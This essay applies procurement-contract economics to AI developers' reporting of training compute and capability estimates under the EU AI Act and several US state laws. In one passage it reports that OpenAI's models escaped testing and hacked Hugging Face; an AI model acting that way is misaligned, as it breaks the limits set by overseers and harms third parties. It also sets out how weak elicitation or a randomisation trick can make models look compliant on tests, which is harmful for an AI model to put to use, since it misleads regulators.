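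One way to protect the ranking is to make the winner's share of any overrun depend on its bid. *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole 1987) studies firms with private information about their future costs, where the winner can later invest in lowering them. In the best auction for the buyer, a firm that announces a lower cost gets a larger fixed payment but must bear a larger share of any overrun. This discourages false low bids. A firm that expects a cost of 120 but announces 100 would pay 4 of the 20 overrun under a flat share of 20 percent, but 12 if announcing 100 meant accepting a share of 60 percent. The buyer can set the terms so that each firm does best by announcing its true expected cost, whatever its rivals do.

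Cross had noticed a rough version of this in defence contracting. A contractor that insisted on an incentive contract instead of cost-plus-fixed-fee probably did not expect an overrun, so officials could learn something about its costs from its choice. Cross found it ironic that people then advertised the underruns on such projects, including a nuclear-detection satellite built by TRW, as proof that incentives controlled costs.

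In *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard*, stopping an inefficient firm from bidding low and then shirking costs the buyer money, and the cost rises with competition. The buyer's best mechanism may therefore limit competition or sometimes award the project to a less efficient firm. In the second case, the buyer chooses that firm deliberately to keep bids honest, not because the bids were misleading.

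The favourable results of McAfee and McMillan and of Laffont and Tirole depend on each firm having only one important secret before it bids, its expected cost. If W is also secret, a buyer that knows the formula can use a firm's lowest target to work out share × cost − W, but not cost or W separately. With a share of 20 percent, a lowest target of 71.4 could belong to a firm with a cost of 100 and a W of zero, or to one with a cost of 120 and a W of 4. If the buyer knew each firm's W, it could allow for it when comparing bids, for instance by adding a handicap to the bid of a firm that stood to gain more from later work.

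### Firms that cannot pay for their losses

The models also assume that a firm can pay whatever it owes. But limited liability means that a company's owners do not have to cover its debts, so a contractor cannot lose more than it has. This can matter even for substantial firms. Cross thought that a plausible overrun on a development contract could equal a quarter or more of the contractor's net worth. Birulin and Izmalkov cite figures from the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet, according to which more than 80,000 US construction contractors filed for bankruptcy between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and liabilities of over $21 billion.

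A firm close to bankruptcy effectively bears a smaller share of any cost overrun than its contract states, because someone else pays whatever it cannot. It can therefore bid lower than a well-financed rival with the same costs. In a model by Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, where firms have identical costs and each knows only its own budget, the firm with the least money wins the contract.

Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono (2023), in *Pay for Performance in Procurement*, let firms differ in both cost and assets. The lowest bidder wins, is paid the second-lowest bid, and chooses how much effort to put into building the project well. If the project turns out badly, the firm owes a penalty, but it can pay no more than its assets plus what is left of the price after construction. When every bidder can pay the penalty in full, the most efficient firm wins. When some cannot, raising the penalty either leaves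 the winner unchanged or replaces it with a firm that has fewer assets and higher costs.

The reason is that a higher penalty raises the bids of solvent firms by more than those of firms that would go bankrupt anyway. In the paper's main example, put here in dollars, the first firm has assets of $1 million and, for simplicity, no construction cost. The second has no assets and would spend $640,000 on construction. The second firm bids $640,000 whatever the penalty is, because it has nothing to lose. The first firm's bid has to cover the penalties it expects to pay and the effort it will make to avoid them:

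| | Penalty of $700,000 | Penalty of $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid of the solvent firm | $577,500 | $697,500 |
| Bid of the firm without assets | $640,000 | $640,000 |
| Winner | Solvent firm | Firm without assets |
| Price the buyer agrees to pay | $640,000 | $697,500 |
| Chance of poor work | 65% | 97% |

The winner changes when the penalty passes $800,000. With a penalty of $900,000, the second firm wins and has $57,500 left after construction. That is all it can lose, so it makes almost no effort, and it goes bankrupt whenever the work turns out badly. Because of the higher penalty, the buyer pays more to a costlier firm for worse work. Raising the penalty further improves the outcome a little, because the price goes up and the winner has more to lose.

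Under the ranking condition, a higher share makes a wrong ranking less likely when firms can pay their losses but differ in W. But it can make a wrong ranking more likely when some firms cannot pay, because only the firms with money bear it. A buyer who sees a suspiciously low bid may not know which of these situations it faces.

Replacing the penalty with a bonus does not generally help. Ganuza and colleagues show that only the difference between the payment for good work and the payment for bad work affects who wins. If the buyer offers a bonus, every firm lowers its bid by the amount of the bonus, so the order of the bids stays the same. A bonus and a penalty can have different effects if firms have to finance construction themselves, because a firm with little money may not be able to bid that low and still pay for the work before the bonus arrives.

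The timing of payment matters more. Birulin and Izmalkov find that if firms have unlimited budgets, the buyer should pay everything on completion, which gives the winner the strongest reason to finish. If budgets are limited, a winner that has received nothing may run out of money, so the buyer should pay part of the price in advance, but less than half. Even then, if firms' budgets differ, the lowest bid does not reliably come from the most efficient firm.

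### How general the problem is

Competitive bidding hides which firm is efficient only under fairly specific conditions. The costlier firm must gain more from winning, or have less to lose, and the buyer must be unable to see this and allow for it. The firm's advantage must also be large enough to offset the share of its extra costs that it would bear. These conditions are easiest to meet under cost-plus contracts, under incentive contracts that leave the firm a small share of costs, and among firms with little money of their own, and hardest to meet when well-financed firms with similar prospects compete for fixed-price contracts.

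Direct evidence of wrong rankings is hard to get because losing firms never do the job, so nobody observes what it would have cost them. Cross's contract data, for example, covered only winners, so they could not show whether low shares attract inefficient firms.

Ganuza and colleagues cite two studies of contractor selection that fit their theory. Decarolis (2014) studied a change in Italian rules that forced public authorities to award more public works to the lowest bidder. As these auctions spread between 2000 and 2006, winning bids fell significantly, but so did the winners' performance. Eun (2018) studied Korean paving contracts where officials screened bidders and excluded abnormally low bids. The winners had higher paving costs, but their better performance and smaller overruns offset those costs. In both countries the lowest bid was often a poor guide to how the job would turn out.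 Neither result shows that the losing firms were more efficient, and in Korea the screening favoured firms with higher costs.

The evidence on penalties is also mixed. Lewis and Bajari (2011) estimated that a day's delay on California highways cost the public $1.75 million, while the contractor's penalty was $40,000. Ganuza and colleagues suggest that buyers may have good reason to keep penalties low, since high ones could attract firms that cannot pay them. But Lewis and Bajari (2014) concluded from Minnesota highway contracts that stronger incentives would bring a net benefit while adding little to contractors' costs.

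## What AI developers must report, and what a lower figure gains them

Reporting a lower figure to a regulator helps an AI developer only by removing or lightening a legal duty, because the developer is not bidding for work. The gain therefore depends on which duties begin at a threshold and how close the developer is to it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already tie duties to training compute. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do so from 1 January 2027.

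### The European Union

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The model's developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

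Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that level, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, which starts when the developer crosses the threshold or learns that it will. In the notification, the developer reports its own compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that estimate. The 30 percent margin of error applies to this estimate, and the developer must document its assumptions and uncertainties.

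Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A developer can be fined for failing to notify or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if it was only negligent.

The European Commission can demand documents and test models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the same access as a developer's own employees, including to source code, model weights (the learned values that make up the model) and the computers that host it. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests, and it can appoint independent experts to run them. In urgent cases, it can keep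 a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so little is known yet about how the Commission will use them. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office, which supervises developers, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, and that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Developers that do not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more requests.

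### California, New York and Illinois

California's threshold is ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer".

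New York and Illinois use the same two tests. New York's legislators first defined large developers by compute but switched to revenue in an amendment that Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. California and Illinois divide the duties in much the same way, although Illinois does not require the framework until 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

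A transparency report need not reveal how much compute the developer used. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists what a report in Illinois must contain: the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The list does not include compute. A developer works out for itself whether it has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, and if it decides that it has not, it has no frontier model to report on. A developer that understated its compute would therefore tend to file no report, and would seldom give a false number that an official could check.

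New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment lowered New York's caps from $10 million and $30 million. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day according to AI Law Wiki. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the same figure for Illinois. In California, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

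Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they are made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A false compute figure does not clearly fall into either category. New York has a similar ban for large developers. The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's civil enforcement targets those developers, so a smaller company that trained a model above 10²⁶ would face less risk of enforcement.

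Each state's attorney general enforces its law. New York is also creating an office that can write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, employees who report problems can sue if their employer retaliates, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the framework rules. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. But a developer that wrongly places itself below 10²⁶ will not hire an auditor, so the audits cannot be relied on to catch that kind of understatement.

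There is no federal equivalent. A 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An approval rule would change the incentives most, because every developer that needed approval would have a reason to make its model look safe, even if it was far above the threshold.

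### Shared-savings terms

Under the AI Act's rules on notification and fines, a developer receives nothing if a model turns out to use less compute than it declared. The state duties described above are also enforced through penalties, and developers are not paid for a gap between declared and actual figures. A shared-savings term in AI regulation is therefore hypothetical.

If a regulator did adopt such a term, the term by itself would reward a high figure, as it does in procurement. Suppose a regulator refunded part of a developer's fees in proportion to the compute the developer declared but did not use. A developer that expected to use 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 2.5 × 10²⁵ and collect a refund without using any less compute than it had planned.

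A government agency could also buy AI development under an ordinary incentive contract. The target would be a cost in dollars, which the contractor might well understate to win the work. This familiar procurement problem would give the contractor no direct reason to misreport FLOP.

### Why the gain is concentrated near a threshold

Let D be what the extra duties cost a developer, including staff time, outside scrutiny and any delay to a release. If the developer's true compute is above the threshold, it saves D by reporting a figure at or below the threshold, but saves nothing by reporting a lower figure that is still above it. D includes only costs that the law adds, so a developer that would run the same safety tests without the law saves less by escaping the duty to run them.

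| True compute | Cut needed to reach 10²⁵ | Figure after a 20 percent cut | Does the 20 percent cut help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9% | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 90% | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 98% | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | No |

Underreporting compute by 20 percent gets a developer down to the threshold only if its true figure is no more than 1.25 times the threshold. A developer at fifty times the threshold would have to hide 98 percent of its compute, so underreporting by 20 percent would gain it nothing.

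A model can be far above one threshold and close to another. At 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would have to hide 91 percent of its compute to escape the EU's heavier duties, but only 9 percent to fall below the state threshold. The developer might report truthfully to the European Commission and still treat itself as exempt in California. The two positions would be hard to reconcile, but the counting rules differ somewhat, and the Commission must keep developers' filings confidential.

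The EU threshold dates from 2023, and models have grown since. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A higher threshold would no longer cover the models just above the current one, and developers near the new threshold would then have the reason to understate their compute.

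Compute matters in a different way in two situations. In the first, a developer above the 10²⁵ threshold argues that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 3 × 10²⁵ could help its case by reporting 2 × 10²⁵.

The second concerns companies that modify someone else's model. As the law firm Slaughter and May explains, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modification that takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the limit if the original took 2 × 10²⁵, since a third of that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴. It is above the limit if the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵, since a third of that is 4 × 10²⁴. Such a company therefore gains from a high figure for the original model as well as from a low figure for its own work.

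### What a lower capability estimate gains

In Europe, a low capability estimate is most useful to a developer that is contesting its model's classification. The developer carries the burden of proof, and weak elicitation would lower the model's benchmark results and strengthen the developer's case. The model is compared with the most advanced models of the time, so the developer of a middling model may have a good case without understating its capabilities.

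The Commission's rules limit what a developer can gain in this way. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers what the model can do without them. It must also keep complying with the heavier duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts those arguments but later learns that the developer's information was substantially wrong or misleading, it can reverse its decision.

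No capability score decides who is covered in the three states, so the large developers' frameworks matter more for capability estimates. If a company has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level, a lower estimate postpones that expense, regardless of the model's compute. This gain is also concentrated near a threshold, but one the company chose itself.

### When a low compute figure is worth less

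In the EU, a figure below 10²⁵ removes the presumption of systemic risk but does not guarantee an exemption. A model still belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

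If a developer should have notified the Commission but didn't, and the Commission finds out, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model first met the condition, and the developer may also be fined. Its gain is then what it saved before the Commission found out, minus any fine. Whether the fines are large enough to deter developers depends largely on the chance of detection.

In the three states, the revenue test has a similar effect. A company with revenue of $300 million that crosses 10²⁶ operations takes on only the lighter duties, so it has less to gain from understating its compute. A company with revenue of $5 billion has more to gain, but only if none of its models is already above the threshold. Once it has trained one frontier model, it is a large frontier developer, and understating the next model's compute would spare it the paperwork for that model without changing its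 status.

A large company cannot easily escape the New York revenue test by training the model in a small subsidiary, because the test counts the revenue of affiliates. Revenue is also harder than compute to understate to one regulator, because companies report it to tax authorities and investors as well.

### Understatement, avoidance, counting choices and silence

A developer can report a low figure, or file nothing, without lying. Suppose a European developer's records contain the following compute for one model. "Synthetic data" means training text the developer generated with another model and kept private.

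| Activity | Compute (× 10²⁴ FLOP) | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.5 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 0.7 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | No |

The activities add up to 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which the developer must count 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The developer may lawfully leave out the failed experiments and the safety tests.

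If the developer also left out the synthetic data, knowing that it counts, the figure would fall to 8.9 × 10²⁴, which would be understatement. If it instead shortened the main run by 0.5 × 10²⁴, the true figure would be 9.9 × 10²⁴ and it would owe no notification, which would be avoidance. If it calculated 10.4 × 10²⁴ and sent nothing, that would be silence, which breaks the law even though the developer has not stated a false number.

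The developer could also publish its synthetic data. Developers need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so 8.9 × 10²⁴ would then be a correct figure. A developer that had hidden its data would give the same total if an official later asked for it, so the official would have to check the underlying records to tell the two apart.

Lawful choices can change the figure by far more than 30 percent. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, even if that was 10²⁶ FLOP, but must count the compute the larger model used to generate private training data. The smaller model can therefore acquire some of the larger one's abilities while its official figure stays well below the threshold. Distillation may explain more of the capable models with low compute figures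 than dishonesty does.

The Commission has ruled out some other ways of lowering the count. Developers must count every operation equally, so they cannot discount the less precise arithmetic that many chips use to save time. If they build a new model from the weights of an old one, they must include the compute that trained the old one. California's rule, as Orrick summarises it, mentions training and later modifications but not synthetic data. On that wording, the developer in the example might correctly count 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations in California and 10.4 × 10²⁴ in Europe.

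The 30 percent margin makes it harder to separate understatement from a lawful choice. Suppose a developer estimates its compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ from its chip records and 9.4 × 10²⁴ from a formula based on the model's size. The higher estimate is 17 percent above the lower one, so either could be within the permitted error. If the developer does not know which is more accurate, it can defend the lower one. If it trusts its chip records and uses the formula only because the answer is below the threshold, it is understating. The Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, which suggests that it did not mean to let developers subtract 30 percent from their best estimate. Only the developer's internal messages could show which estimate it believed.

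A developer near the threshold can also understate compute in its first estimate, which it makes before the main training run. If it forecasts 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run it expects to reach 1.1 × 10²⁵, it can delay notifying the regulator until the total approaches the threshold. It must track its compute use during training, so a low forecast gains it weeks or months of delay rather than a permanent exemption.

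Keeping a model in-house to avoid EU duties is also risky. Many of those duties apply to models that a developer places on the market, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public. A developer that treats an internal model as exempt could therefore fail in its legal duty to notify while believing that it is practising avoidance.

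## Whether the procurement finding carries over to AI filings

The claim that AI developers will understate, and that their filings will therefore tell regulators little, rests on four premises:

1. The developer knows its figure better than the regulator does.
2. A lower figure brings the developer a benefit.
3. The benefit exceeds the expected cost of a correction.
4. Careful and careless developers therefore file similar figures, and the filings do not tell them apart.

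Premises 1 to 3 together predict understatement. Premise 4 adds pooling, which can make low bids a problem in procurement. For training compute, the evidence for premise 1 is strong, but premises 2 and 3 hold only for some developers under some laws. Premise 4 also holds for training compute, for a reason that has little to do with dishonesty.

### Matching a bid with a declaration

Each part of a cost-sharing contract has a rough counterpart in an AI filing:

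| Cost-sharing contract | AI filing | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target cost in a bid | Declared compute or capability estimate | The figure may describe a finished training run, not a forecast |
| Winning the award | Escaping a duty, or getting approval | One developer's exemption does not cost another developer its own |
| Profit that depends on the target | Duties and possible fines | No payment follows the figure |
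| Audited cost | Verified compute | Often nobody produces it |
| The firm's efficiency | The developer's care | Compute does not measure care |

The most important difference from procurement is that developers do not compete with each other when they file. Bidders have to undercut each other, so a rival's low bid gives a firm a reason to bid even lower. A developer that wants an exemption only has to get its figure down to a fixed threshold. It gains nothing by going lower, and its rivals' figures don't affect the outcome. An approval rule like the one in the MONITOR Act would create competition only if the government limited the number of approvals.

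The absence of payments removes a restraint on understatement as well as a reward. Under an incentive contract, a contractor that states a cost of 90 and spends 100 pays a share of the overrun, but a developer that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ pays nothing in proportion to the gap. The developer is in much the same position as a cost-plus-fixed-fee contractor, which pays no share of an overrun, except that the developer may face a fine.

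To pay a contractor, the government also has to learn its actual cost, so every cost-sharing contract eventually yields a final figure to compare with the estimate. This is why Cross and Fisher could study overruns on hundreds of contracts. No such comparison happens when a developer decides it is exempt.

### What only the developer knows

A developer has chip records and training code that the regulator normally lacks. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that developers typically keep their data, model weights and training methods private, often with the protection of trade-secret law. California's SB 53 is designed around this imbalance. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while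 government bodies check the claims.

Outsiders can estimate compute only roughly. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Where developers had published too little for a direct calculation, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to reveal a 20 percent understatement. For example, it estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

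Some of Epoch's estimates also depend on what developers choose to reveal. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch used that figure to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Governments may not know much more. South Korea's AI law imposes safety duties on models that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, according to The Asia Business Daily. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model anywhere met the law's criteria. Yet Epoch lists xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two may not conflict, because the Korean criteria may cover more than compute.

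Premise 1 is weaker for capabilities. A developer that tests its model briefly may not know what the model can do, and outsiders with better methods may find out first. But the developer knows how much effort it put into testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. A developer that stops early and reports a low score has not understated if it honestly expects that more testing would not raise it, but the regulator still receives a low figure.

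### What a low figure is worth

Under the AI Act and the state laws, a developer benefits from reporting a low compute figure mainly near a threshold. Lobbying suggests that some companies care where the threshold is set. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the EU to raise the 10²⁵ threshold because it risked being too blunt. This is only weak evidence for premise 2, since a company can want a higher threshold and still report truthfully under the current one.

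A developer may gain more from a low capability estimate, because a government can restrict a model for being too capable. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports a senior South Korean official's warning that export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time. He cited a US control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. A developer that feared losing foreign customers would have a reason to present its model as less capable, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

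Developers do not always want lighter duties, though. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it asked for a stricter law in August, after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer far above the threshold cannot easily escape the duties, and it may prefer rules that also bind its competitors.

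### Whether the gain outweighs the risk

Let D be what the extra duties cost, F the fine for a false figure, and q the chance that the regulator finds out. Suppose a developer that gets caught pays the fine and also has to carry out the duties in full. Reporting truthfully costs D, while understating costs q × (D + F) on average. Understating is therefore cheaper when

q < D / (D + F)

The table applies this to duties that cost 10 million, an invented figure, in euros or dollars as the law requires:

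| Fine | Understating is cheaper if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| €600 million (EU maximum for a turnover of €20 billion) | 1.6% |
| €15 million (EU maximum for a turnover of €500 million or less) | 40% |
| $1 million (New York's cap for a first violation) | 91% |

A large company in Europe that expected the maximum fine would have to be almost certain of escaping detection for understatement to be profitable. A company facing New York's cap could expect to profit even with a 90% chance of being caught. Jie reports that South Korea's fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,300) and that a company pays it only if it ignores an order to comply. The South Korean government has also promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions.

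These figures leave out lawsuits, bad publicity and the regulator's loss of trust, all of which make getting caught worse for a company. Actual fines may also be far below the maximum. Whether Premise 3 holds therefore depends heavily on the law and the company, and nobody yet knows how often regulators will detect a false figure.

Even where understating would serve a developer better than telling the truth, keeping training compute below the threshold may serve it better still. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several ways to keep a model's capabilities while using less training compute. They estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to about ten times, and that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model answers questions can cut it by about 100 times. The Commission's guidelines have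 since narrowed some of these routes, for example by counting fine-tuning. But *Beyond Training* found that all existing thresholds apply only to training compute, not to the compute a model uses to answer.

Avoidance makes every answer more expensive, because it uses extra compute at the answering stage, but it carries no fine. Companies in other industries have done the same. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, give the example of a 2001 Chrysler that the company designed to count as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules than a passenger car. They expected similar behaviour under the AI Act, because firms would want to escape the cost of compliance without breaking the letter of the law and being fined, but they found little documentation of it at the time. On this reasoning, developers near a threshold would change their training more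 often than they would falsify a figure.

### Whether filings separate careful developers from careless ones

A buyer can use honest bids to identify the efficient firm, because that firm has the lower expected cost, but a regulator cannot use honest compute figures to identify a careful developer. A careful developer and a careless one may each train a model with 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and honestly report that figure. Premise 4 is therefore right that compute figures fail to separate the two, but the reason it gives is wrong.

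Worse, capability estimates can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose two developers have models that could each complete 60 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. The careful developer tests thoroughly and reports 58 percent, while the careless one tests briefly and reports 35 percent. A regulator that relied on these scores would worry more about the careful developer. A difference in testing effort is enough to cause this error, whereas a wrong ranking in procurement requires the costlier firm to value the contract more or have less to lose.

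Deliberate understatement would add to the problem in one direction only. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) discusses a model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a capable AI agent can imitate a less capable one, but a less capable agent cannot necessarily fake abilities it lacks. If the same is true of developers, high test results are credible. Pooling would occur among the low results, where a regulator could not tell weak models from strong ones whose developers had tested them poorly or understated their abilities.

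A classic argument in economics predicts the opposite of pooling. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how private information can "unravel" when people can prove what they know. For example, three developers might have true compute of 6, 9 and 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the regulator might assume that a silent developer is at the average, 9. The developer at 6 proves its figure to get lighter treatment. The average of the two silent developers is now 10.5, so the developer at 9 proves its figure too. The regulator can then infer that the remaining developer is at 12.

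The unravelling argument holds only if developers have an easy, reliable way to prove their claims and the regulator assumes the worst about those that don't disclose. Ansari found no such method in the EU, US or British arrangements, and under the threshold laws a developer that files nothing looks like an exempt one until someone checks. Neither condition is met yet, so little unravelling is likely.

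A regulator that can gather its own test evidence may be able to separate compliant from non-compliant developers without relying on their word. Singh and colleagues worked out exactly when this is possible for a regulator that sees only a model's outputs. Rules that attract every compliant developer and deter every non-compliant one exist if and only if the non-compliant models form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

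Many sensible rules break this condition. Suppose a model must score above 65 percent on each of two groups of users. One model scores 90 and 50, another scores 50 and 90, and both fail. A developer that picks one of the two at random to answer each request scores 70 on both groups and passes, without improving either model. A rule based on a single average score does not have this weakness.

Imperfect filings can still be useful. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to rely on AI systems of unknown quality, and even partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad ones. But the participants were users of AI, while a regulator deals with developers who have more reason to shape what they disclose.

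### Five rules and the direction of bias

The same developer could report too high or too low depending on what the law attaches to its figure:

| Rule | Predicted bias | Closest procurement counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing below the declared figure | Up | Shared-savings term |
| Penalty for exceeding the declared figure | Up | The contractor's share of an overrun |
| Duties above a threshold | Down, near the threshold | None |
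| Charge for each unit reported | Down throughout | None |
| Scarce approvals for the lowest declared figures | Down, as far as officials will believe | Competitive bidding |

The upward bias from a reward follows from Fisher's analysis of target costs. A penalty has a similar effect, because it gives the developer a reason to add a margin to its forecast. Suppose a training run is equally likely to use any amount of compute from 10 percent below the forecast to 10 percent above it. A developer that declares its forecast will exceed the declared figure half the time. If it adds 5 percent, it will exceed the declared figure a quarter of the time, and if it adds 10 percent, it never will.

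A small understatement of compute helps a developer avoid a threshold duty only if its true figure is just above the threshold. Under a charge per unit of compute, an understatement would save money at any level, and the largest developers would have the most to gain. At €100,000 for each 10²⁴ FLOP, a 20 percent understatement would save €220,000 for a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and €10 million for one at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

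If approvals were scarce, developers would compete for them as bidders compete for procurement contracts. For example, the government of a region short of electricity might permit only one large training run and choose the developer that declared the least compute. If there were no penalty for using more than declared, every applicant would declare the lowest figure officials would believe. The applicants would all declare about the same amount, so officials couldn't tell from the filings who would use the least.

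A penalty for exceeding the declared figure would limit this, as the contractor's share does in procurement. Suppose the penalty is €2 million for each 10²⁴ FLOP of excess. Developer A expects to use 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP and values the permit at €10 million. Developer B expects to use 12 × 10²⁴ and values it at €16 million. A can declare as little as 5 × 10²⁴ before its penalty uses up the value of the permit, and B as little as 4 × 10²⁴, so B can win despite using more. At a penalty of €4 million, the lowest figures are 7.5 and 8, and A can win. The condition for a wrong ranking is the same as in bidding, with the penalty in place of the contractor's share:

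extra value of the permit > penalty × difference in compute

Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws involve choosing among developers in this way, so the procurement finding about low bids has no direct counterpart under them.

### Combining a refund with a threshold

A law could contain both a shared-savings term and a threshold, which would pull the declared figure in opposite directions. Suppose that:

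- a developer receives €0.5 million for each 10²⁴ FLOP it declares but does not use, and pays the same amount for each 10²⁴ FLOP above its declaration;
- declaring more than 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP brings duties that cost €3 million;
- officials will accept any figure within 25 percent of the developer's true forecast.

The developer's best choice is either the threshold itself or the highest figure officials will accept:

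| True forecast (× 10²⁴) | Highest acceptable figure | Result of declaring 10 | Result of declaring the highest | Best declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.75 | Not acceptable | +€0.88m | 8.75 (too high) |
| 9 | 11.25 | +€0.50m | −€1.88m | 10 (too high) |
| 11 | 13.75 | −€0.50m | −€1.63m | 10 (too low) |
| 12.8 | 16 | −€1.40m | −€1.40m | Either |
| 13 | 16.25 | −€1.50m | −€1.38m | 16.25 (too high) |
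| 20 | 25 | Not acceptable | −€0.50m | 25 (too high) |

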